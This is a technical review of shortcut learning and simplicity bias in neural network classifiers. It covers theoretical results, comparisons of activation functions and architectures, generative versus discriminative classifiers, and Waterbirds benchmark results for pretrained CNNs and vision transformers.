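$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. Each additional unit of description length lowers the limit by the same factor. If far more sets of weights classify by colour than by orientation, training is more likely to end at one that uses colour.

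The argument has two gaps. First, the formula concerns randomly chosen weights, but the data and the optimiser determine the path that training takes. Second, the complexity estimates come from a CNN, so they partly measure what is easy for that type of network. Another architecture might need a different number of parameters for the same cue.

### Predictivity and availability

A cue in real data is usually less reliable than the core feature, so the practical question is how much reliability a network will give up for ease. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, study this by varying two properties separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They generate each example as follows:

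1. Choose the label $y$, which is −1 or +1.
2. Draw a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$ from normal distributions with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$ and variance 1. Within each class, the two values have a correlation of 0.6.
3. Multiply each value by an amplification factor $\alpha_i$ and a random direction $w_i$ of length 1, which gives a vector of 100 numbers, $e_i=\alpha_i w_i z_i$.
4. In some experiments, pass this vector through a random network with $\eta_i$ layers. This is called nesting, and more layers make the original value harder to recover.
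5. Add the shortcut vector and the core vector to get the input $x$.

Amplification and nesting control availability, while the means control predictivity. The predictivity $\rho_i$ is the probability that $z_i$ has the same sign as the label. To obtain a given predictivity, the mean has to be

$$\mu_i=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i-1),$$

where $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. For a predictivity of 0.9, the inverse error function of 0.8 is 0.906, and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives 1.28. The two class means are therefore at +1.28 and −1.28, and 10% of each class falls on the wrong side of zero. For a predictivity of 0.85, the means are at +1.04 and −1.04.

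Because the two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier uses the shortcut somewhat. Its weights are proportional to $\mu_s-0.6\mu_c$ for the shortcut and $\mu_c-0.6\mu_s$ for the core feature. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, these expressions equal 0.27 and 0.66, so the core feature gets about two and a half times as much weight. Adding the shortcut to the core feature raises accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.7%, so there is little statistical reason to use it.

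Hermann and colleagues test a trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, including many in which the two disagree. From its answers they compute a reliance score between −1 (core feature only) and +1 (shortcut only), and then subtract the score of the ideal classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

If both features have a predictivity of 0.9, the ideal classifier weights them equally and its reliance is zero. If the shortcut is less predictive, the ideal reliance is negative. In that case, a positive shortcut bias means the network uses the shortcut more than the data justify, though the core feature may still have more influence on its answers.

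The main experiments used a fully connected ReLU network of depth 8. When the features were equally predictive, the network preferred the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even if it was less predictive.

### Depth, nonlinear units and pixel count

Hermann and colleagues then varied the network while keeping the data the same. The shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

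They also varied the activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. When the shortcut cue was as predictive as the other cue but amplified 32 times as much, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger shortcut bias than networks with linear units, which pass on the sum unchanged and had relatively little bias. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a shortcut bias. The choice of activation function could therefore change which cue a network prefers.

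Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When the two features were equally amplified, networks preferred the one that had passed through fewer layers.

In images, increasing the number of pixels an object covers acts like amplifying a cue. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on pictures of a circle and a square, where the shortcut value set the circle's colour and the core value set the square's. When both colours were equally predictive, shortcut bias grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. With an availability ratio of 4, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does.

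Experiments on Waterbirds support this explanation. The bird matched the label in 99% of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 made many more errors on birds with mismatched backgrounds, and its accuracy fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting squares of the background or removing the background's colour reduced these errors without changing how predictive the background was. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise, so the other two changes better isolate the effect of the background's availability.

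### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why nonlinear units produce a bias:

1. If a two-layer network is very wide, a simpler method called kernel regression approximates its training. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is a measure of how similar two inputs are to the network. The more similar they are, the more a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$.
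2. The learned function is a sum of certain patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the kernel reproduces up to a constant factor. An eigenfunction $\phi$ with factor, or eigenvalue, $\lambda$ satisfies
$$\lambda\,\phi(x)=\int k(x,z)\,\phi(z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$
where $p$ is the distribution of the data.
3. With linear units, only one eigenfunction has an eigenvalue above zero. Amplifying a feature in the calculation can make the network's output larger or smaller, but the output keeps the same pattern.
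4. With ReLU units, there are two such eigenfunctions. One is linear, and the other involves the squared cosine of the angle between the input and the class mean. Amplifying a feature changes the proportions of the two, so the pattern changes.
5. The sensitivity $\zeta_i$ measures how this pattern responds to a small change in the amplification of feature $i$. It is a derivative of the alignment between the original and changed predictions. For linear units, the two features have equal sensitivities in every derivative. For ReLU units, they are equal up to the eighth derivative, and the ninth gives

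$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=5670\,\frac{m_1^8\,m_2^8}{(m_1^2+m_2^2)^9}\,(m_1^2-m_2^2),$$

where $m_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$ multiplied by its mean $\mu_i$. Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean.

The formula describes a trade-off between availability and predictivity. A core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 has a mean of 1.282, and a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has a mean of 1.036. The shortcut has the larger product of amplification and mean once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's.

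This result gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the first difference appears only in the ninth derivative. The proof covers two-layer networks and amplification, so it doesn't explain the effects of depth or nesting. It also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close to their mean, whereas in the experiments the standard deviation was 1 and the means were at most 1.28 from zero.

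### Large groups and top eigenfunctions

The assumption that classes are tightly packed can hide an effect of group size. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops this assumption and studies linear networks on data that form several clusters. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the kernel in the argument above.) Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label, as most Waterbirds images do.

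They prove that directions pointing towards large clusters have large eigenvalues. The error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the network learns these directions first.

Their second result concerns the network after training with a squared-error loss. If the cluster means are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is

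$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\|\mu_k\|$ is the distance of its mean from zero and $\sigma_k^2$ is its variance. Suppose there are two large clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each, all with means at a distance of 1. The formula then gives these weights:

| Variance within each cluster | Weight for a large cluster | Weight for a small cluster | Ratio |
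|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.826 | 0.200 | 4.1 |

When the clusters are very tight, the final network gives large and small clusters almost equal weight. With more realistic variation, the large clusters have four times as much influence as the small ones, even after training has converged.

Linear networks can therefore favour a shortcut too. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which concerns how features are amplified, whereas Lim and colleagues vary the number of examples that support each feature.

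Another explanation attributes shortcut learning to the usual classification loss, which keeps rewarding a larger margin (a more confident score for the correct label) even after the network has classified an example correctly. One proposed remedy is to penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty grows, the relative weights in a linear network approach those produced by squared-error loss. Those weights still favour the large clusters, so controlling the margin can't remove the bias completely.

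The proofs apply only to linear networks, and the result about learning speed also assumes infinite width. The researchers also tested the idea on a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA. On both datasets, the shortcut labels aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was likely from the start. A large eigenvalue also does not always mean that a feature has a large final influence, because moving a cluster's mean further from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

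### How an early cue can block a later feature

In the kernel approximation, a network's features stay fixed during training, but practical networks also learn new ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a network that learns features can prioritize a shortcut when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard training method and adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time.

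Each input in their model is a list of $d$ values, all −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same. Under this rule, called XOR, neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is a spurious cue that differs from the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers.

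Training has two main phases. In the first, the weights for the cue and for XOR both grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the cue also gets an extra push about $\sqrt d$ times larger, so the cue soon dominates the output. In the second, the network already classifies most examples correctly and confidently, so these examples contribute little to further learning. The cue's growth slows, but the cue is already strong enough to suppress the XOR feature's growth.

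As $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions, provided that the share of exceptions, $\lambda$, shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$. This happens even with enough training that the network would have learned XOR without the cue. Because $\lambda$ must shrink towards zero, the theorem describes an extreme correlation and doesn't cover a fixed share of exceptions, such as the 5% in Waterbirds.

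LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a fixed share of exceptions using simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 input values and 10 hidden units, the XOR feature stayed suppressed when 10% of examples were exceptions. With a large enough share of exceptions, the cue's weights grew too far and then shrank, which allowed some units to learn XOR. Other units kept the cue, so the network had separate parts for the two features. This would help explain why last-layer retraining can work, since it could give more weight to the units that had learned XOR, the core feature.

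The simplified calculation follows a single unit after the cue has reached its stable level. The XOR feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, and it approaches zero as the exceptions disappear. In this simplified model, a network can still learn the core feature from a few exceptions, but it needs more training as they become rarer. This fits the Dominoes results, where the vehicles were decodable at correlations of 95% and 99% but not reliably at 100%.

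The theorem applies only to two-layer networks trained on a fresh batch of examples at every step, with input values of −1 or +1 and a single cue. Like the other proofs, it concerns fully connected networks, so it can't be used to predict whether a CNN or a transformer would rely more on a particular cue.

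## Design choices that change the preferred cue when training from scratch

Experiments can compare designs that the proofs above don't cover. The clearest comparisons train every network from random starting weights, which rules out pretraining as the cause of any difference. These comparisons can show that a design choice changes the preferred cue, but most use small networks and cues that the researchers added. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a big model or with a naturally occurring cue.

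### Activation functions

ReLU and tanh units both give a network a shortcut bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for activation functions with a different preference by learning them from data. They define a function by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points, typically between −5 and 5, and join the points with straight lines. It can therefore take almost any shape. The learning procedure has an inner loop that trains the network and an outer loop that adjusts the function:

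1. Set all the heights to zero, or to the heights of a ReLU.
2. Give the network new random weights, and draw new sets of training and validation examples.
3. Train the weights for a fixed number of steps without changing the activation function.
4. Measure the loss on the validation examples, and adjust the heights to reduce it.
5. Return to step 2 and train for longer each time, until validation performance gets worse.

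Because the weights are new in every round, the function can't adapt to one particular network, and other networks can use it later.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of a handwritten digit (from the MNIST dataset) and a small photograph (from CIFAR-10). In training, both tiles indicated the label. A fully connected ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph indicated the label. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one using validation images in which only the digit indicated the label and the other using images in which only the photograph did. Networks with these functions, trained on the same ambiguous collages, relied more on the corresponding tile.

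Changing one part of the architecture changed which cue the networks preferred, so gradient-based training doesn't force a network to use the simplest feature. The training process still matters, because accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit. The method also needs validation images that separate the two cues, so someone has to know in advance which cue is spurious.

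Another experiment supports the idea that simple functions are common because they take up more of the space of possible weights. Teney and colleagues trained networks on a table of electricity data, then made random changes to their weights. They measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how much the output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. The most accurate network applied learned activation functions directly to its inputs. Random changes to its weights produced much more complex functions than random changes to a ReLU network's weights did, so the activation function had changed which functions were common.

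On four ordinary image datasets, learned activation functions gave little or no improvement over ReLU. When learning started from ReLU, it produced a function close to GeLU, a smooth variant that many networks already use. Simplicity bias seems to suit ordinary image classification, so removing it altogether could make a model worse at recognising the core feature.

### Low and high frequencies

Simplicity can also refer to the frequencies in an image, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and colour and high frequencies are fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured how strongly models respond to each. They used pretrained CLIP models, so the study doesn't compare models trained from scratch, but it does vary the activation function within one network.

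They split each image into low, middle and high bands. For two images from different classes, they gradually blended one band of the first into the same band of the second and added up the changes in the model's score for the label. The sensitivity $S$ is this sum divided by the distance between the two bands, and simplicity bias is measured by $S_{\text{low}}/S_{\text{high}}$. The table gives the results after fine-tuning.

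| Image network | Activation function | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-50 | Smoothest variant tested | 3.22 | 1.33 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101 | ReLU | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101 | Smoothest variant tested | 4.03 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

Smoother activation functions made both ResNets less sensitive to fine detail and had little effect on their sensitivity to gradual changes. The transformer had the highest ratio, twice that of ResNet-50. This is weak evidence about the effect of attention, because ResNet-50's ratio was almost three times that of ResNet-101, which has the same basic design.

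Whether a higher ratio helps depends on the task. Chang and colleagues found that models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from new conditions, while models with a weaker one better resisted adversarial changes designed to fool them. The ratio also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from other cues. A stretch of water and a bird's overall shape both contain low frequencies, so a model with a high ratio could rely on either.

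### Convolution, attention and full connection

Convolution should make an object's position harder to use as a shortcut. Suhail and Sethi (2025) tested this in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* by adding a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to images, at a different position for each class. They used four datasets of digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs. They trained a fully connected network, a CNN and a vision transformer on each dataset, then compared accuracy on test images with and without the square.

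All three networks were almost perfectly accurate with the square and much less accurate without it. On every dataset, the transformer lost the most accuracy and the CNN the least. The CNN's smaller loss fits its design, but convolution only reduced reliance on position.

The transformer may have lost more accuracy partly because it was worse at recognising the objects, since transformers learn less well than CNNs from small datasets. The test doesn't account for how accurate each network would have been if it had never seen the squares. A higher learning rate and longer training both increased reliance on the square in all three networks.

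Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added shortcuts based on brightness in a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. CNNs with a low learning rate again resisted the shortcuts best. Transformers without position vectors almost entirely ignored the objects, possibly because they process an image as an unordered collection of patches, which makes shapes hard to recognise but leaves brightness easy to detect.

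The CNN's advantage doesn't extend to texture. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, trained a CNN, a fully connected network, a vision transformer and a sparse CNN on 28 × 28 pixel images. Every square was striped and every circle was dotted, so shape or texture alone was enough to classify the 5,000 training images. The objects varied in size and position. Kayyam used no augmentation and averaged ten runs per condition.

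All the networks were nearly perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the predictions followed texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

In Kayyam's comparison, the fully connected network and the transformer preferred texture, as the CNNs did. This is a reason to doubt Kayyam's conclusion that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. Another possible explanation is that texture is more available, since it fills the whole object while shape is visible mainly at the edge. Hermann and colleagues also found that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. In their tests, architecture had a small but significant effect on texture bias.

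*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* tests models by suppressing cues, but Kayyam objects that suppression leaves traces of both cues. On Kayyam's own images, however, suppression and conflict tests gave the same result, so the choice of test alone doesn't explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. The studies also used very different images and training.

*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) proposed keeping only the largest activations in a layer, an operation called Top-K, to make CNNs rely more on shape. In Kayyam's test, the sparse CNN was substantially more accurate on the conflicting images and on shape alone. Sparsity did not help on textured versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the effect may depend on the simple shapes.

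Kayyam also recommends capsule networks, which represent how the parts of an object fit together. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* tested several of them on images with conflicting shape and texture and found that, contrary to expectation, they did not favour shape more than CNNs do.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small CNNs and small attention-based networks on two tasks. One task used four shapes and four textures, with shape as the label. The other used handwritten digits drawn with textured strokes. For the digits, the researchers varied how often texture matched the label in the first stage of training, then trained for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on images where texture was a strong cue. The table shows how the networks classified test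 images in which shape and texture indicated different classes.

| Training images | CNN: correct | CNN: followed texture | Attention: correct | Attention: followed texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, texture highly predictive | 5.6% | 87.9% | 3.8% | 93.7% |
| Digits, texture matched 25% of the time at first | 63.3% | 13.5% | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| Digits, texture always matched | 3.2% | 90.1% | 48.0% | 40.1% |

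On the shapes, the two designs differed by less than 2 points in accuracy. On the digits, the attention-based network was 32 points more accurate than the CNN when texture was unreliable at first and 45 points more accurate when texture was fully reliable. Making texture fully reliable lowered accuracy by 60 points for the CNN and 47 points for the attention-based network. Architecture therefore mattered almost as much as the data on the digits, but hardly at all on the shapes.

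Training order had a large effect on both designs. Training the CNN first on shapes with random textures raised its accuracy on conflicting images from 5.6% to 81.2%. The attention-based network improved from 3.8% to 64.3% when it was trained first on a mixture of images that emphasised structure, such as silhouettes and edges.

These gains may not last. In another experiment, Park and colleagues added textures to CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18. At first, texture matched the label only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes, and the two networks averaged 30.5% accuracy on images where texture and label conflicted. One epoch of training with a highly predictive texture reduced this to 4.7%, and after 48 epochs it was zero.

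### Attention and recurrence

Before transformers, many text models were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a common type. To compare its simplicity bias with a transformer's, researchers use Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return one of two values. A function's sensitivity is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output:

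$$\mathcal S(f)=\Pr_{x,i}\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big],$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. With three bits, there are eight inputs and three possible flips for each, which makes 24 cases:

| Rule | Flips that change the output | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 8 of 24 | 0.33 |
| Return the majority value | 12 of 24 | 0.50 |
| Check whether the number of ones is even (parity) | 24 of 24 | 1.00 |

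A rule that uses a single cue has low sensitivity. In the XOR model described earlier, for example, the spurious cue has a sensitivity of $1/d$ and the core feature, which depends on two of the $d$ inputs, has a sensitivity of $2/d$. A preference for low sensitivity would therefore favour the spurious cue.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers prefer functions with low sensitivity, meaning the output rarely changes when one input bit is flipped, more strongly than LSTMs do. They trained both on 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks made no training errors. Many functions fit such data, and the transformers consistently learned ones with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did. Transformers with random weights also tended to have lower sensitivity, so the difference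 exists before training.

The preference helps when the correct rule depends on only a few bits. Transformers learned parity over 4 of 40 bits, which has a sensitivity of 0.1, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted all the training examples for this task but scored close to chance on new ones. On parity over all 40 bits, which has the maximum sensitivity, LSTMs succeeded and transformers struggled.

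Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that low sensitivity directly explains the transformers' success with sparse rules. The two designs also performed similarly on related tasks with inputs of varying length, and transformers didn't consistently have lower sensitivity on two film-review datasets. The result therefore can't be used to predict which design would rely more on a spurious word in real text.

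Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Trapped by Simplicity* that the preference can also be harmful when the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. They computed each label from the original bits, then flipped each bit with a fixed probability. They trained networks on the noisy bits and tested whether the networks had learned the rule that gives the right answer for clean bits.

Noise can make a simpler rule the best choice for the training data. Suppose the label is 1 only if four particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. If all four noisy bits are 1, the probability that the original bits were all 1 is only $0.7^4=0.24$. The best guess is therefore 0 for every input, which is a constant rule with zero sensitivity.

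For parity and for the majority of an odd number of bits, the correct rule is also the best rule for noisy data. Transformers learned sparse versions of both tasks more reliably than LSTMs did. With moderate noise on the majority tasks, a typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

Random rules that depend on only a few bits gave a different result. Across 3,200 of these rules, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the correct rule. This alone doesn't prove that simplicity bias was responsible, because the simpler rule was often also more accurate on the training data.

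To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues chose a case in which the correct rule and a much simpler one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers converged on the simpler rule, while the LSTMs overfitted and learned neither. With an added loss term that penalized low sensitivity, the transformers could learn the correct rule, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. The penalty didn't help when the simpler rule was much more accurate.

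These failures required fairly high noise rates, and the experiments used random strings with independent bit flips. The experiments show that a transformer can get stuck on a simple rule, but they don't measure how often this happens with natural text or images.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative: they estimate $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$, and choose the most probable label. A generative classifier instead learns how probable the input is for each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

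$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

A generative classifier picks the label that makes the whole input most probable, weighted by how common each label is. It differs from a discriminative classifier in training objective and decision rule, but both can use the same network design. With perfect estimates, they would give the same answers, because $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)$ for a given input. Any difference comes from what imperfect networks learn from limited data.

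In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they added noise to it and had the model predict that noise given each possible label. They repeated this with different noise and chose the label with the lowest average prediction error. For text, they put a marker for each possible label at the start and chose the label that made the text most probable.

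All the models were trained from scratch. In the table, the harder test is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not). For Camelyon17 (tissue images), it is accuracy on images from a new hospital. For FMoW (satellite images), it is accuracy on later images from the worst region.

| Dataset | Standard: ordinary test | Generative: ordinary test | Standard: harder test | Generative: harder test |
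|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on every harder test. On Waterbirds, it even exceeded the 60% to 75% that pretrained ResNet-50s reached with standard training. Its advantage over other corrections was sometimes small. On CelebA, for example, a discriminative model trained on equal numbers of each class reached 68.9%.

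The image results don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and a different design from the ResNets. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size is an unlikely explanation, but design remains a possible one. The text experiment is a cleaner test because Li and colleagues trained the same network with both objectives on CivilComments. The generative version had higher worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one (61.4% versus 35.7%) but lower average accuracy (79.8% versus 91.4%).

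A discriminative network has little left to learn from examples it already classifies confidently. Li and colleagues propose that a generative network keeps learning from them because it must also model the rest of the input. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation. For examples that followed the cue, the gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) soon vanished during discriminative training but not during generative training.

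A model that learns all the features may still weight them wrongly. Li and colleagues also compared a generative and a discriminative linear classifier on artificial data with a core feature, a spurious cue and noise. When the core feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier almost ignored the cue and did better on examples that didn't fit the cue's usual pattern. When they made the core feature four times as variable, it did worse than the discriminative classifier on both the ordinary and the harder test.

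Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, argue that this linear comparison favoured the generative method because its assumptions matched the artificial data exactly. They repeated the comparison with two small neural networks of 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, using the same optimiser and a cue that matched the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had the higher worst-group accuracy. As they added noise inputs, the generative network's accuracy fell almost to chance, which fits the fact that it has to model every input, including the irrelevant ones. The ranking was the same for two small transformers.

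They also tested the objectives on film-review sentences that a language model had rewritten in Shakespearean English or Gen Z slang. When style matched sentiment 90% of the time, average accuracy was about 90% for both BERT, a discriminative transformer, and a generative GPT-2, but worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in design and pretraining.

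On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues got the opposite result to Li and colleagues. The table shows worst-group accuracy for models trained from scratch at three sizes. The last row gives results for a GPT-2 that was trained to predict the whole text followed by the label, and that classified using only the label prediction.

| Model | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
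| BERT, discriminative | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-2, label predicted last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% |

The zero isn't evidence of a shortcut, because that model's average accuracy and F1 score match those of a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic. Such a classifier would be right about 89% of the time without using any cue. The comparison between the larger models is more informative, but it is still between BERT and GPT-2. Li and colleagues also tried predicting the label last, which made no difference in their matched comparison.

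Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how readily the models label comments toxic. Li and colleagues selected models by their accuracy averaged over the classes, and their generative model's average accuracy was 79.8%, lower than if it had labelled every comment non-toxic. A model that labels more comments toxic could become more accurate on a group of toxic comments and less accurate overall, while relying just as much on words about identity. Comparing the models at the same false-alarm rate would test this explanation.

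Generative classification also takes more compute to run. A text model has to process the input once for every possible label, and a diffusion model has to process it many times per label, which Li and colleagues consider impractical at present.

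## Comparing pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers

People who build an image classifier usually fine-tune a pretrained network, so they choose a set of weights as well as an architecture. Ghosal and colleagues claimed in an influential 2022 paper that, with enough pretraining, vision transformers are more robust to spurious correlations than CNNs. Their measurements support this for the models they compared, but later results don't support it as a general rule.

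### The 2022 results on Waterbirds

Ghosal and colleagues compared transformers of three sizes with three Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs based on a version of ResNet. They tested each design with weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and with weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million by their count). The transformers with ImageNet-21k weights are called ViT, and those with ImageNet-1k weights are called DeiT.

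The study fine-tuned each model on Waterbirds with standard training and measured its worst-group accuracy. It also measured consistency by pasting each bird onto both a land background and a water background. Consistency is the share of correctly classified birds for which the prediction stayed the same when the background changed.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Worst group, ImageNet-21k | Worst group, ImageNet-1k | Consistency, ImageNet-21k | Consistency, ImageNet-1k |
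|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Base | 86.1 | 89.3% | 44.6% | 93.9% | 71.9% |
| Transformer, Small | 21.8 | 85.5% | 46.7% | 93.3% | 74.3% |
| Transformer, Tiny | 5.6 | 71.7% | 41.8% | 77.6% | 71.1% |
| CNN, R50x3 | 211 | 80.5% | 60.3% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| CNN, R101x1 | 42.5 | 77.5% | 64.9% | 92.2% | 80.8% |
| CNN, R50x1 | 23.5 | 75.1% | 63.5% | 88.9% | 78.7% |

With ImageNet-21k weights, the Base transformer (ViT-B/16) beat the largest CNN by 8.8 points, although it has fewer than half as many parameters. With ImageNet-1k weights, it trailed by 15.7 points. The Small transformer led the smallest CNN by 10.4 points with the larger pretraining set and trailed it by 16.8 with the smaller one. These two models are almost the same size, so a difference in parameter count can't explain either gap.

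The consistency scores differ much less. ViT-B/16 scored only 1 point higher than the largest CNN, partly because consistency is averaged over all the birds rather than measured on the hardest group. The test also used 11,788 pairs, which equals the number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined, so the pairs probably include birds that the models saw in training.

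The gap was much larger in another test. Ghosal and colleagues showed the models land and water scenes without birds, and checked whether a confidence score could separate these from Waterbirds images. The AUC was 0.91 for ViT-B/16 and 0.59 for the largest CNN, whose score hardly distinguished the two sets.

Their explanation is that pretrained transformers learn more from the few training images that contradict the cue. To test this, they removed more and more of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land before fine-tuning. Both the Small transformer and the smallest CNN got worse, but the CNN declined faster. With 90% of these images removed (about five left), the CNN's performance was close to random.

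### Restricting attention to nearby patches

Ghosal and colleagues also proposed that global attention partly explains the transformers' advantage. In the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, they let each patch attend only to patches within a set distance, while the class token could still attend to the whole image. As the distance shrank, worst-group accuracy fell steadily on both Waterbirds and CelebA. At a distance of 2, the model misclassified every image in the smallest Waterbirds group.

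This shows that the trained model needed its long-range connections. It is weak evidence that global attention makes a design more robust, because Ghosal and colleagues restricted attention only at test time, and cutting connections in a trained network can damage it in many ways. A fairer test would compare a transformer trained with local attention to one trained with global attention.

Swin, whose attention is local throughout training, comes closer to such a test. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 83.4% for Swin and 73.3% for DeiT, which uses global attention. A transformer can therefore do fairly well on Waterbirds without global attention in every block. Whether local attention is better remains unclear, because the two models also differ in other parts of their design.

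### A modern CNN reaches the same accuracy

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, responded to the claim by testing ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that adopts several design and training choices from transformers. They used the Large version, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection (which they call ImageNet-22k) and then trained further on ImageNet-1k. After standard fine-tuning on Waterbirds, ConvNeXt reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy and ViT-B/16 reached 89.3%. The ViT result had a standard deviation of about 2 points across three runs, so the two results are indistinguishable.

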